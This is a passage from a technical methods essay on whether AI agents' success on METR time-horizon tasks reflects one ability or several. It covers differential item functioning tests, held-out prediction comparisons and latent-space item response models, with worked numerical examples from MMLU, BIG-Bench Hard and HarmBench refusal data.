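Here s_ij is +1 if the two tasks are in the same group and −1 if they are not. D is therefore large when success on a task tends to come with success on other tasks in its group and failure on tasks outside it. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.2 means essentially one dimension and a value above 1 means strong multidimensionality. In the example with a γ of 0.3 logits, D would be about 0.56 if there were two equally large domains and every task had a 50% chance of success. It would be lower in a real suite, where many tasks are far too easy or too hard for most agents.

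DETECT usually searches for the grouping of tasks with the highest D, and that highest D will be above zero by chance even if there is only one ability. An analyst can guard against this by using half the agents to find the groups and the other half to calculate D, but that leaves only 13 agents for each step. Using domains chosen in advance avoids the search and keeps all the agents.

### Predicting hidden results

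A more direct test compares how well one-ability and several-ability fits predict hidden results. The analyst hides some cells of the table, estimates both fits from the rest, and uses each fit to assign a probability to every hidden result. Each fit's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results, measured in nats. A fit with more abilities always matches the visible data at least as well, but it predicts the hidden cells better only if the extra abilities capture a pattern that also holds there.

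The comparison tests different things depending on which results are hidden from the fit. *Model selection methods for item response models*, a Stanford dissertation, distinguishes between predicting missing answers for people already in the data and predicting all the answers of a new person. A test for a second ability should hide only some of each agent's results, because the rest are needed to estimate where that agent is strong. Nguyen and Fithian instead hid whole task families from all agents, which suited their question of how human time relates to difficulty.

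For horizon data, the analyst should hide all of an agent's runs on a task together. If only one run out of six were hidden, the other five would usually reveal whether it passed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent given the fitted curve.

A high score for a one-ability fit doesn't show that one ability is enough unless that fit is compared with one that uses more abilities. Luo and colleagues estimated question parameters from 57 of their language models, then predicted hidden answers by the other 14 with 83.3% accuracy. This shows that the models' estimated abilities carry useful information, but a fit with more abilities per topic might have predicted the answers more accurately.

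### A detectable second ability in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 language models with public weights to test whether science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions draw on the same ability as the rest. They used the exam designers' division of the subjects into 19 STEM and 38 non-STEM to avoid choosing groups that suited the data.

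Their two-ability fit gives each language model a STEM and a non-STEM ability and estimates a correlation of 0.965 between the two. As a check that does not depend on this fit, they split the exam into parts of equal length and corrected the correlation between STEM and non-STEM scores for measurement error. The corrected correlation averaged 0.977 over 200 random splits and did not reach 1 in any of them.

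They also hid a random 5% of the answers from both fits. The two-ability fit predicted the 703,696 hidden answers better by 243.6 nats, which is 8.2 times the standard error. The standard error is probably too small, because many of the 1,000 language models are closely related, with only 50 combinations of base model and size among them. Even so, this result and the split-half check together are good evidence that the two abilities are not identical.

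However, the difference is tiny for any one answer. The 243.6 nats, divided by the number of hidden answers, come to about 0.00035 nats each, so the typical probability assigned to the actual answer rises by 0.035% of its value. *The InterModel Vigorish as a Lens for Understanding (and Quantifying) the Value*, by Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, develops an index for such comparisons that expresses predictive accuracy as a weighted coin. If the one-ability fit were as accurate as predicting a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, adding the second ability would be like raising that 80% to about 80.03%. In a horizon fit with a slope of 0.6, a gain of this size would correspond to misjudging agents' horizons in a domain by only about 7%.

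Even when two abilities differ little on average, the difference can matter for particular language models. Paquin and Jain put STEM and non-STEM abilities on the same scale and found that the two were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the language models. But Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM. Someone choosing a language model for mathematics would want to know this, even though the second ability barely improves predictions overall.

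Changes in ranking are harder to interpret. Of the top 50 language models by overall score, 22% fall out of the top 50 on STEM questions. But the STEM part has fewer questions, so its scores are noisier. On random sets of the same number of questions, 14.4% fall out on average, and on random sets of 19 whole subjects, 22.4% do. The STEM questions therefore change the top 50 no more than an arbitrary selection of subjects does.

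### Few agents and uneven coverage

Agent data are far scarcer than MMLU answers. Nguyen and Fithian's 26 agents and 228 tasks give at most 5,928 cells, one for each agent-task pair. Suppose a second ability improved predictions by as much per cell as in MMLU, with the same variability, and the analyst hid each cell once. The total gain would be about 2 nats, only three-quarters of its standard error. A test on this suite could miss a second ability of that size, so failing to find one would not show that there is only one ability.

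Larger differences are also hard to measure. If an agent attempts 25 tasks in a domain, with a 50% chance of success on each, the standard error of its logit in that domain is 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in the time horizon. With 26 agents and a correlation of 0.9 between their abilities in two domains, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.79 to 0.95, even if every ability were known exactly.

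Statistical models with many parameters can also give unstable estimates. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) note in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that many fitting procedures become unstable or sensitive to the analyst's choices with 200 questions and 50 respondents, nearly twice the number of agents METR has. Luo and colleagues tried to fit several abilities to their 71 language models but gave up because the estimates were unstable.

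Not every agent has attempted every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyses METR's public records of individual runs. The 20 language models with enough repeated runs in Time Horizon 1.1 have usable results on 193 to 228 tasks each. In the older release, the range is 66 to 169 out of 170 tasks, and some models cover only a few task families. If the missing tasks are mostly from one domain, an agent's estimated overall ability reflects the remaining domains. If METR repeated or skipped tasks for reasons related to their difficulty, this could bias the comparison further.

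Each domain's tasks also cluster at certain lengths, so a difference in slope can look like a difference in skill. Suppose two agents both have a two-hour horizon, one with a slope of 0.5 and the other with a slope of 0.7. Their logits are 1.5 and 2.1 on 15-minute tasks, and −1.5 and −2.1 on 16-hour tasks. If all the short tasks are software and all the long ones machine learning research, the second agent appears 0.6 logits better at software and 0.6 worse at research. Testing whether the agents differ in skill requires tasks of similar length from both domains.

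### Shared progress over time

Agents in the data were released over several years, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. This makes abilities correlate across domains even if, among agents released at the same time, skill at one kind of work is unrelated to skill at another.

Let an agent's abilities in two domains be

x = T + u and y = T + v

where T is the progress that both share by the agent's release date, and u and v are the agent's own departures from that trend. Suppose u and v each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, and T has a variance of R and is unrelated to both. The covariance of x and y is R + r and each has a variance of R + 1, so their correlation is

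(R + r) / (R + 1)

If u and v are unrelated and shared progress has nine times their variance, the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9.

| Variance of shared progress (R) | Correlation when r = 0 | Correlation when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

For time horizons, it is realistic for the trend's variance to be nine times the variance of u and v. If horizons double every seven months and releases are spread evenly over six years, the trend covers 10.3 doublings and has a variance of 8.8. If an agent's horizon in each domain typically differs from the trend by a factor of two, u and v each have a standard deviation of one doubling and a variance of 1. The correlation between horizons in the two domains is then 0.90, even if u and v are unrelated. Among agents released within a single year, it would be only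 0.20.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about correlations between benchmarks. Language models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, so correlations are higher for benchmarks with few results spread over a long period. Epoch AI says this helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, even though current language models differ.

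The correlation over time is useful for predicting that a 2026 agent will beat a 2022 agent in both domains, but it is of little use for predicting which of two 2026 agents will be better at cybersecurity. For that purpose, an analyst should compare agents of similar date or remove the trend by regressing each domain's ability on release date and correlating the residuals. In the example with R = 9 and r = 0, removing the trend lowers the correlation from 0.9 to zero.

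Both remedies make the correlation between domains harder to estimate. Comparing only agents released around the same time leaves fewer agents. With ten agents and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. Removing the trend keeps all the agents, but errors in their estimated abilities then make up a larger share of the remaining variation. If the errors have the same variance as u and v, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. The analyst must therefore correct for measurement error, for example by splitting each domain's tasks in half as Paquin and Jain did.

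The relative difficulty of tasks may also change between model generations. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of MMLU questions separately from older and newer language models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. Measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.97. Some questions had become easier or harder relative to others, and removing the trend in overall ability does not correct for this.

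### A test on run-level horizon data

METR's public records allow a direct test. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 24,008 runs, according to Zhao. Including the older release would add agents, but the two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent. Many of the added agents would also be old, which would increase the influence of shared progress.

The analyst should assign each task to a domain before looking at the results, and compare domains only at task lengths where each domain has tasks from several families. The analyst should also keep tasks that every agent or no agent solves. In Zhao's simulations, dropping them biased an estimate of how the risk of failure changes during a task.

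Three fits are needed to separate a second ability from simpler explanations:

| Fit | Abilities per agent | What can differ between domains |
|---|---|---|
| A | One | Difficulty |
| B | One | Difficulty and slope |
| C | One per domain, with correlations | Difficulty, slope and each agent's ability |

All three fits should estimate each task's difficulty from the results, using human time as a starting point, so that an unusually hard task does not count as a weakness of particular agents. They should also account for the similarity between repeated runs and include a trend in ability by release date, which fit C should estimate separately for each domain. If C does better than B, that is evidence that agents have different strengths, whereas B doing better than A shows only that slopes differ between domains.

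For each prediction, the analyst should hide one agent's runs on a whole task family, so that the prediction can't rely on that agent's results on near-duplicate tasks. Other agents' results still show how hard the family's tasks are. Confidence intervals should come from resampling task families and developer lineages, because related language models are likely to have similar strengths.

Two controls would show whether an advantage for fit C reflects real differences between domains. The first is to reassign whole task families to domains at random and repeat the test, as Paquin and Jain did with whole subjects. The real domains should improve predictions more than the random ones. The second is to hold out one batch of runs and predict its results from another batch, because a technical fault could make an agent fail many tasks in a domain at once. Zhao found no clear sign that runs in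 the same batch resemble each other more than runs in different batches, but that test would have missed a moderate effect.

Before running the real comparison, the analyst should simulate agents with the same release dates and missing cells as the real data, using values of γ that typically change domain horizons by factors of 1, 1.4, 2 and 4, to see how large a difference the test can detect. The analyst should also decide beforehand what size of change counts as small. For instance, one ability could count as enough for comparing agents whose horizons differ fourfold if the upper confidence limit for the typical change is below a factor of 1.4.

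If the simulations show that the test would often miss a twofold change, METR would need more agents rather than more runs, because repeated runs of one agent on one task usually give the same result. Even if abilities were measured perfectly, METR would need about 25 agents from around the same date to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 between two domains from one of 0.9. Nguyen and Fithian had only slightly more agents than that across all dates.

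## Testing whether some tasks favour some agents: differential item functioning

Psychometricians say an exam question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question with complicated wording may be harder for people working in a second language than for native speakers who are just as good at mathematics. A gap in raw pass rates does not show DIF, because one group may be more able. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call that kind of difference "impact" and point out the need to "compare the comparable".

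A DIF test needs less data than a fit with a separate ability for every agent in every domain, because it estimates only one difference between two groups. But it can detect only strengths that the members of a group share.

### Two ways to form the groups

The groups can be developer lineages, such as agents built on OpenAI's models and agents built on Anthropic's. The test shows whether one lineage does better on cybersecurity tasks than its overall ability predicts. In the extended horizon equation, DIF between lineages X and Y in a domain is the average γ of X's agents minus the average γ of Y's. If these averages are +0.3 and −0.3 logits, the DIF is 0.6 logits. Finding no DIF would not prove that one ability is enough to explain the agents' success. If half of each lineage's agents are strong at cybersecurity and the other half are weak, the averages are equal even though the agents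 have different strengths.

The groups can also be humans and AI agents. METR's fit measures difficulty by human time, so tasks that take humans equally long count as equally hard for humans, whatever the domain. If the cybersecurity tasks are harder for agents than software tasks of the same length, they function differently for agents and humans. The domain shift δ is the size of this difference.

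Such a shift may come from the human completion times. Suppose the people who attempted the cybersecurity tasks were less well prepared than those who attempted the software tasks, and took twice as long as they otherwise would have. Every agent's cybersecurity horizon would then double, which is a shift of +0.6 logits at a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, and the agents would seem unusually good at cybersecurity. This error would be the same for all agents, so it could not create DIF between lineages.

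### Matching and the odds ratio

The classic test for DIF comes from Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who devised it for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands with similar overall scores and compares the groups only within each band.

Suppose agents from lineages X and Y have similar overall success and each lineage makes 40 runs on cybersecurity tasks:

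| | Successes | Failures | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage X | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| Lineage Y | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |

The odds ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10 logits. At a slope of 0.6, that difference multiplies the horizon by 2^(1.10/0.6), or about 3.6. If lineage Y has a one-hour horizon in cybersecurity, lineage X has a horizon of about 3.6 hours, even though the two lineages succeed equally often overall.

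With several bands, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the tables into one odds ratio:

OR = Σ (A_k D_k / N_k) ÷ Σ (B_k C_k / N_k)

In band k, A_k and B_k are X's successes and failures, C_k and D_k are Y's, and N_k is the total number of runs. To see why the bands matter, suppose strong agents of both lineages succeed on 80% of cybersecurity runs and weak agents of both succeed on 20%. X has 80 runs by strong agents and 20 by weak ones, while Y has 20 and 80. X then succeeds in 68 of 100 runs and Y in 32, so the raw odds ratio is 4.5. Within each band the lineages succeed equally often, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1 and the whole gap is impact.

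Educational Testing Service, the American exam organisation, treats odds ratios below 1.5 as negligible and those of 2 or more as large, with equivalent limits for ratios below 1. At a slope of 0.6, ratios of 1.5 and 2 correspond to horizon factors of 1.6 and 2.2, so the difference between X and Y would count as large. But its size is uncertain. If all 80 runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the horizon factor is about 1.2 to 11. If each lineage's 40 runs are instead eight agent-task pairs with five identical results each, one lineage succeeded on six pairs and the other on four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Repeated runs in METR's data usually agree, so the second calculation is closer to the truth.

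Matching also depends on a good measure of overall ability. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that this is not true under the two-parameter model, so groups with equal scores can still differ in ability. In horizon data, agents also have not all attempted the same tasks. An analyst would therefore do better to match agents on fitted ability than on their number of successes.

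### Differences that depend on ability

Logistic regression replaces the bands with a continuous score:

logit p = c₀ + c₁R + c₂G + c₃RG

R is the test-taker's score on the other questions, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If c₂ is nonzero and c₃ is zero, the group difference is the same at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. If c₃ is nonzero, the difference changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, if R is zero for an average agent, c₂ is zero and c₃ is 0.5, then lineage X leads by 0.5 logits among agents one unit above average and trails by 0.5 among agents one unit below. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio could be near 1 because the two differences cancel.

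For horizon tasks, the regression should also include human time and let its effect differ between lineages. Otherwise, a difference in how success changes with human time could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used both methods to compare people with language models. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test and from over 4,800 people to a 40-question university entrance exam, and they collected 20 sets of answers from each of six chatbots. Logistic regression flagged ten questions in each test. In chemistry, the chatbots did better than students with the same overall score on questions governed by formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states. They did worse on questions that required reading diagrams, noticing implications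 of the wording or carrying out long calculations.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions. The two methods disagreed about which group was favoured on every question they both flagged, most likely because a sign was reversed. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot answers were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel result indicated a chatbot advantage.

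To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated both tests 50 times. Logistic regression flagged no questions in the entrance exam, but in chemistry it repeatedly flagged three that were barely related to overall performance. This check does not account for the 120 sets of chatbot answers coming from only six chatbots. Randomly sampled people are independent of each other, whereas 20 attempts by one chatbot mostly repeat the same strengths and weaknesses.

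### Testing a whole domain at once

Testing tasks one by one is a poor way to find a difference between domains, because an advantage that is small on each task can be important across all of them. SIBTEST, the simultaneous item bias test, can instead compare groups on a bundle of tasks. The analyst matches agents on their scores outside the bundle, then calculates how many more of the bundle's tasks one group solves on average:

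B = Σ w_k (X̄_k − Ȳ_k)

Here X̄_k and Ȳ_k are the two lineages' average bundle scores among agents with matching score k, and w_k is the weight of that score. According to *Validation of a mobility item bank for older patients in primary care*, a medical application of the method, the bundle effect is the sum of the effects on the individual items.

Suppose lineage X has a 10-point advantage on each of 20 cybersecurity tasks, with success rates near 50% and ten matched agents from each lineage. On one task, the advantage is less than half its standard error. Across the bundle, it adds up to two extra tasks solved per agent, which is about twice the standard error if the tasks are otherwise independent. But if X is 10 points better on web security and 10 points worse on cryptography, the differences cancel in a bundle with equal numbers of both, and the bundle shows no DIF.

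SIBTEST also corrects for noise in the matching scores. If lineage X averages 70% on the matching tasks and Y averages 50%, an X agent that scores 60% was probably unlucky, and a Y agent with the same score was probably lucky. With a reliability of 0.8, the best estimates of their true scores are 62% for the X agent and 58% for the Y agent. Without the correction, X would appear to have an advantage in almost any bundle.

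### Why the result depends on the anchors

A DIF test has to assume something about which tasks do not favour either group. These tasks are the anchors, and they put the two groups on a common scale. Suppose X and Y perform equally well in three domains and X is 1.2 logits better in a fourth, cybersecurity. Different anchors give different accounts of the same results:

| Anchor | X's overall lead | DIF in software | DIF in machine learning | DIF in reasoning | DIF in cybersecurity |
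|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Cybersecurity | +1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Average of all four | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

In each domain, the overall lead and the DIF add up to the same total in every row, so no amount of data from these tasks can show which row is right. Matching on overall success corresponds to the last row. It counts part of X's cybersecurity advantage in the overall lead, which makes X seem weak in the other domains. The difference between cybersecurity and software is 1.2 logits in every row, so it does not depend on the anchor. This is the same double difference that separates an interaction from a domain shift. In comparisons between humans and agents, too, only the difference between two domains is independent of the anchor.

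Educational testers often choose anchors from experience with earlier exams. Nobody knows in advance which agent tasks favour no lineage, so an analyst may have to choose anchors from the results. One method, purification, removes flagged tasks from the matching score and repeats the test until the set of flagged tasks stops changing. It can fail if many tasks have DIF, because they distort the first matching score.

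Another method chooses the scale on which the absolute DIF values have the smallest sum. In the example, it chooses the software row, where the sum is 1.2, over the cybersecurity row, where the sum is 3.6. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get valid confidence intervals with this method. For tasks with equal discriminations, the method finds the right scale whenever more than half the tasks have no DIF. If X were 1.2 logits better in two of four equally large domains, every scale between the two possible accounts would have the same sum, and the method could not choose. An analyst comparing a few broad domains should therefore report the results under several anchors.

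### How DIF relates to a second ability

One explanation of DIF is that a task depends on a second ability on which the groups differ. *Examination of Gender-Related Differential Item Functioning Through Poly-BW Indices* attributes this account to Robin Shealy and William Stout, who developed SIBTEST. In symbols, let θ be the ability on which the analyst matches agents, η a second ability, w its weight on the task and b the task's difficulty:

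logit p = θ + wη − b

Among agents with equal θ, the DIF between lineages X and Y is w times the difference in their average η. A second ability therefore creates DIF only if the task draws on it and the lineages differ in it. If the analyst matches agents on both abilities, the DIF should disappear.

For example, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. When they matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on one overall refusal score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 requests. When they instead used separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, only one flag remained. A fit with these three abilities also predicted held-out results better than the best one-ability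 fit, with an average error of 0.258 against 0.322.

The same data show how DIF differs from impact. Language models with public weights averaged 0.507, against 0.776 for those available only through their developers. But after the researchers matched the models on refusal ability, the test flagged no request as favouring either group.

The developers' models may still behave differently, even though the number of flags dropped from 13 to one. If OpenAI's models were better at refusing every copyright request, matching on copyright scores would hide this completely, because it compares only models that are equally good at refusing such requests. Matching within a domain can reveal unusual tasks in that domain, but testing whether the whole domain favours some models requires matching on tasks outside it. Even within the cybercrime requests, two flags remained. Stewart and colleagues also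 warn that models from one developer are not independent, which may have produced some of the original flags.

### Developer lineages and near-tied rankings

The largest test of DIF by lineage is in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026). It used answers from 1,823 to 5,000 language models on each of five benchmarks. The models belong to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi lineages, and many are versions that third parties modified and published.

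To adjust for ability, the researchers first summarised each model's answers by several underlying dimensions, without using the lineage labels. They chose the number of dimensions, which ranged from 8 to 128, by how well it predicted held-out answers. They then estimated how much easier or harder each question remained for each lineage. A question has low DIF if these estimates differ little between lineages.

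The researchers split the accounts that had published the models into two halves. They used one half's models to find the low-DIF questions and checked how the rankings of the other half's models changed when only those questions counted. They then swapped the halves. This way, no account's models influenced the choice of questions they were ranked on. The selected questions made up half of each benchmark and kept its mix of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same size and mix.

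Overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different lineages swapped places. Among pairs whose full scores were within one percentage point, many more did:

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning problems | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
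| MMLU | Exam questions | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The choice of questions therefore matters for close comparisons in four benchmarks. With a different method of adjusting for ability, the excess of reversals over random selections in those four fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 points. Differences between lineages don't explain all of the effect, because near-tied models from the same lineage also reversed order about 10 points more often than on random questions.

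No lineage gained consistently from the change. The DIF on individual questions reappeared in the other half of the accounts, with median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, but the researchers could not link it to any broad type of content. They had two language models label 250 pairs of high-DIF and comparison questions for features such as spatial reasoning, and no feature passed their test.

These results are weak evidence on whether one lineage is better at a whole domain, because adjusting for up to 128 dimensions would remove most domain strengths before the search for DIF began. The reversals also matter little for horizons. On tasks with even odds of success, a difference of one percentage point in success rate is 0.04 logits, or about 5% of a horizon at a slope of 0.6. METR's estimates are too uncertain to rank agents that close together.

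### Interactions without predefined groups

DIF tests miss differences between agents in the same group. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) avoids groups altogether by placing every language model and every question on a map:

logit p = θᵢ + eⱼ − dᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the overall ability of language model i, eⱼ is the easiness of question j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the model and the question on the map. A model does better on nearby questions than its overall ability predicts, and questions that favour the same models end up close together.

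In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (November 2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues fitted such a map to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Two of the models, versions of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, got nearly the same number of questions right (3,253 and 3,239), but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong.

That number alone is not evidence against a single ability, because two models with an independent 56% chance of getting each question right would disagree on about 2,800 of them. The evidence comes from which questions the Phi and DeepSeek models disagree on. The Phi model got 92.0% of questions about adjective order right and the DeepSeek model 56.0%, while on questions about geometric shapes the Phi model got 21.6% and the DeepSeek model 55.6%. These gaps are far too large to be chance, and they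 favour different models.

Some of the differences reflect answering habits rather than skill at a kind of problem. In a task about who is lying, one language model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the opposite. When the researchers estimated such tendencies and removed them from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

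Interactions remained after this adjustment. In a separate analysis of 100 language models, the researchers let each model have its own strength for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still reduced the average error on held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332 nats, and it helped in all ten repetitions. This gain is about 60 times what Paquin and Jain gained from a separate STEM ability in MMLU. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and statistical models differ, and because closely related language models in the same data make each other's answers easier to predict.

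Agent tasks rarely have yes-or-no answers, but agents also have habits, such as submitting work without testing it. If a habit makes an agent fail mainly in one domain, it will look like a weakness in that domain's skills. An analyst cannot tell the two apart from a map alone and also has to examine how the agent failed.

Translating a question can shift its difficulty as much as the invented lineage difference of 1.10 logits. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translated questions with their English originals, using the questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages as anchors. It flagged 48.3% of questions in a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% in a version of MMLU, with average absolute shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits. However, these are shifts on single questions and can partly cancel across a domain.

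### DIF by domain on time horizon tasks

No published study appears to apply DIF by domain to time horizon tasks. None of the eight works that Zheng and Yang list as closest to their own covers agent tasks. The evidence on lineages therefore comes from benchmarks of short questions, where a language model answers without running commands or correcting its mistakes.

METR's run-level data could be used for a bundle test. An analyst could match agents by their performance on tasks outside cybersecurity, compare matched agents from different lineages on the cybersecurity tasks, and then do the same for each other domain. The analyst would need to handle task lengths, release dates and repeated runs as carefully as in a test for a second ability.

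The number of agents would still limit how small a difference the test could detect. Suppose each lineage has ten agents, their cybersecurity horizons typically vary by a factor of two around the lineage's average, and each agent attempts 25 cybersecurity tasks with a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The standard error of the difference between lineages is then about 0.32 logits, even if the matching is perfect. A difference would have to be about 0.9 logits, or a factor of 2.8 in the horizon, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

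## What agent task data show about a single ability

Several researchers have reanalysed agents' results on METR's tasks and on similar benchmarks, and all of them assume each agent has a single ability. No published study appears to have fitted a model with several abilities to METR's public runs. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from how accurately single-ability models predict results, how well their estimates carry over from one benchmark to another, and which patterns they leave unexplained.

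### One ability with flexible task difficulty

METR's equation treats two tasks as equally hard if they take humans equally long. Nguyen and Fithian relax this but keep one ability per agent. In the notation used so far, their main fit is

logit pᵢⱼ = θᵢ − β bⱼ

bⱼ = f(log₂ tⱼ) + u_F + eⱼ

Here f is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty and never falls as human time rises. The term u_F makes all tasks in family F harder or easier, and eⱼ does the same for a single task. These terms are the same for every agent. A domain is a group of families, so the fit can account for domain shifts, but it has no term for an agent that is unusually good at one domain.

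The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less extra ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve could bend this way if tasks of different lengths involve different kinds of work. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out one cluster of similar tasks at similar lengths in METR's data.

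Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by predicting results on held-out task families and scoring the predictions in 12 ways. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12, mostly because it improved predictions for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. This is good evidence about how human time relates to difficulty, but no evidence about the number of abilities, because every fit in the comparison assumed a single ability.

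Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of agents' abilities closely match METR's time horizons. They put the abilities on METR's scale using two constants, a shift and a multiplier, chosen to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996. If agents' horizons were spread evenly over eight doublings, from 4 minutes to 17 hours, the two estimates would typically differ by only about 10%.

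An agent's standing therefore barely depends on whether difficulty follows METR's straight line or the more flexible curve. However, both methods reduce an agent's record to one number, and they would agree even if agents had very different strengths. In a Rasch fit to agents that have attempted the same tasks, ability depends only on the total number of successes. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, similarly finds that METR's horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of the agent's total score. Two agents with opposite strengths can have the same total, so both methods would rate them equal. Nguyen and Fithian assume that one number per agent is enough, and they do not test this or claim to have settled it.

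### Large differences between tasks of the same length

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also lets a task's difficulty differ from what human completion time would predict. He fits a two-parameter item response model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions and give a range of plausible values for each estimate. The model gives each agent a single ability, which depends partly on the agent's release date.

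Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20. A one-hour task can therefore be as hard as an average task that takes most of a day, or as easy as one that takes a few minutes.

Some of this spread comes from errors in the human times, which Moss treats as exact. Barry's note for METR estimates the size of these errors. Combining the two analyses on a logarithmic scale suggests that these errors would account for about a quarter of Moss's variance for a task with one successful human attempt, and just under half for a task whose time is an expert's estimate. More than half of the variance therefore seems to have other causes, such as tasks that need an unusual insight or have confusing instructions.

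These task residuals apply to every agent, so they are compatible with a single ability. They also mean that a surprising failure may not reflect a weakness in the agent. If Claude fails a 10-minute task, an analyst should first check whether other agents of similar ability fail it too.

Moss compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time and found they fitted the past about equally well. All four versions had one ability per agent, so the comparison could not reveal a second ability. He suggests that someone could let discrimination vary with both the agent and the task, which would allow some agent-specific patterns, but he doubts this would change the picture much. He did not test it. His main question was how to forecast horizons, and differences between contemporary agents matter less for that.

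### Why repeated runs usually agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs were unanimous, against an expected 60%. That difference alone doesn't show how many abilities are involved. If agents always passed tasks below a certain difficulty and always failed tasks above it, all their sets of runs would be unanimous, yet one ability would explain every result.

Differences in difficulty shared across agents account for part of the excess, because the 60% figure assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard. Suppose an agent makes six runs on each task at its horizon. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks. With the spread in difficulty that Moss estimates, and an average success curve that still falls by 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, the share would be about 37%.

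METR's figure for the GPT-5 agent near its horizon is higher still, at about two-thirds. The comparison is rough, but it suggests shared difficulty is only part of the explanation. Some tasks seem to suit particular agents, so one agent reliably solves a task that another of equal ability reliably fails. This is an agent-by-task interaction, the same kind of departure as γ but for a single task instead of a whole domain.

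Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by drawing a separate chance of success for each agent on each task. The draws are centred on the chance predicted from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and a parameter ρ sets how widely they vary. For example, if the predicted chance is 50% and ρ is 0.3, the actual chances have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. In about 25% of sets of six runs, all six succeed or all six fail, compared with 3% if every chance were exactly 50%.

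In their fit, each draw is independent of the others. If an agent does better than predicted on one cybersecurity task, this does not raise its predicted chance on the next. A second ability would create exactly that connection. Without it, the interaction could come from many unrelated causes:

- The agent's training data included a solution to one task.
- The agent misreads one set of instructions in the same way on every run.
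- One task needs a tool that the agent's software handles badly.

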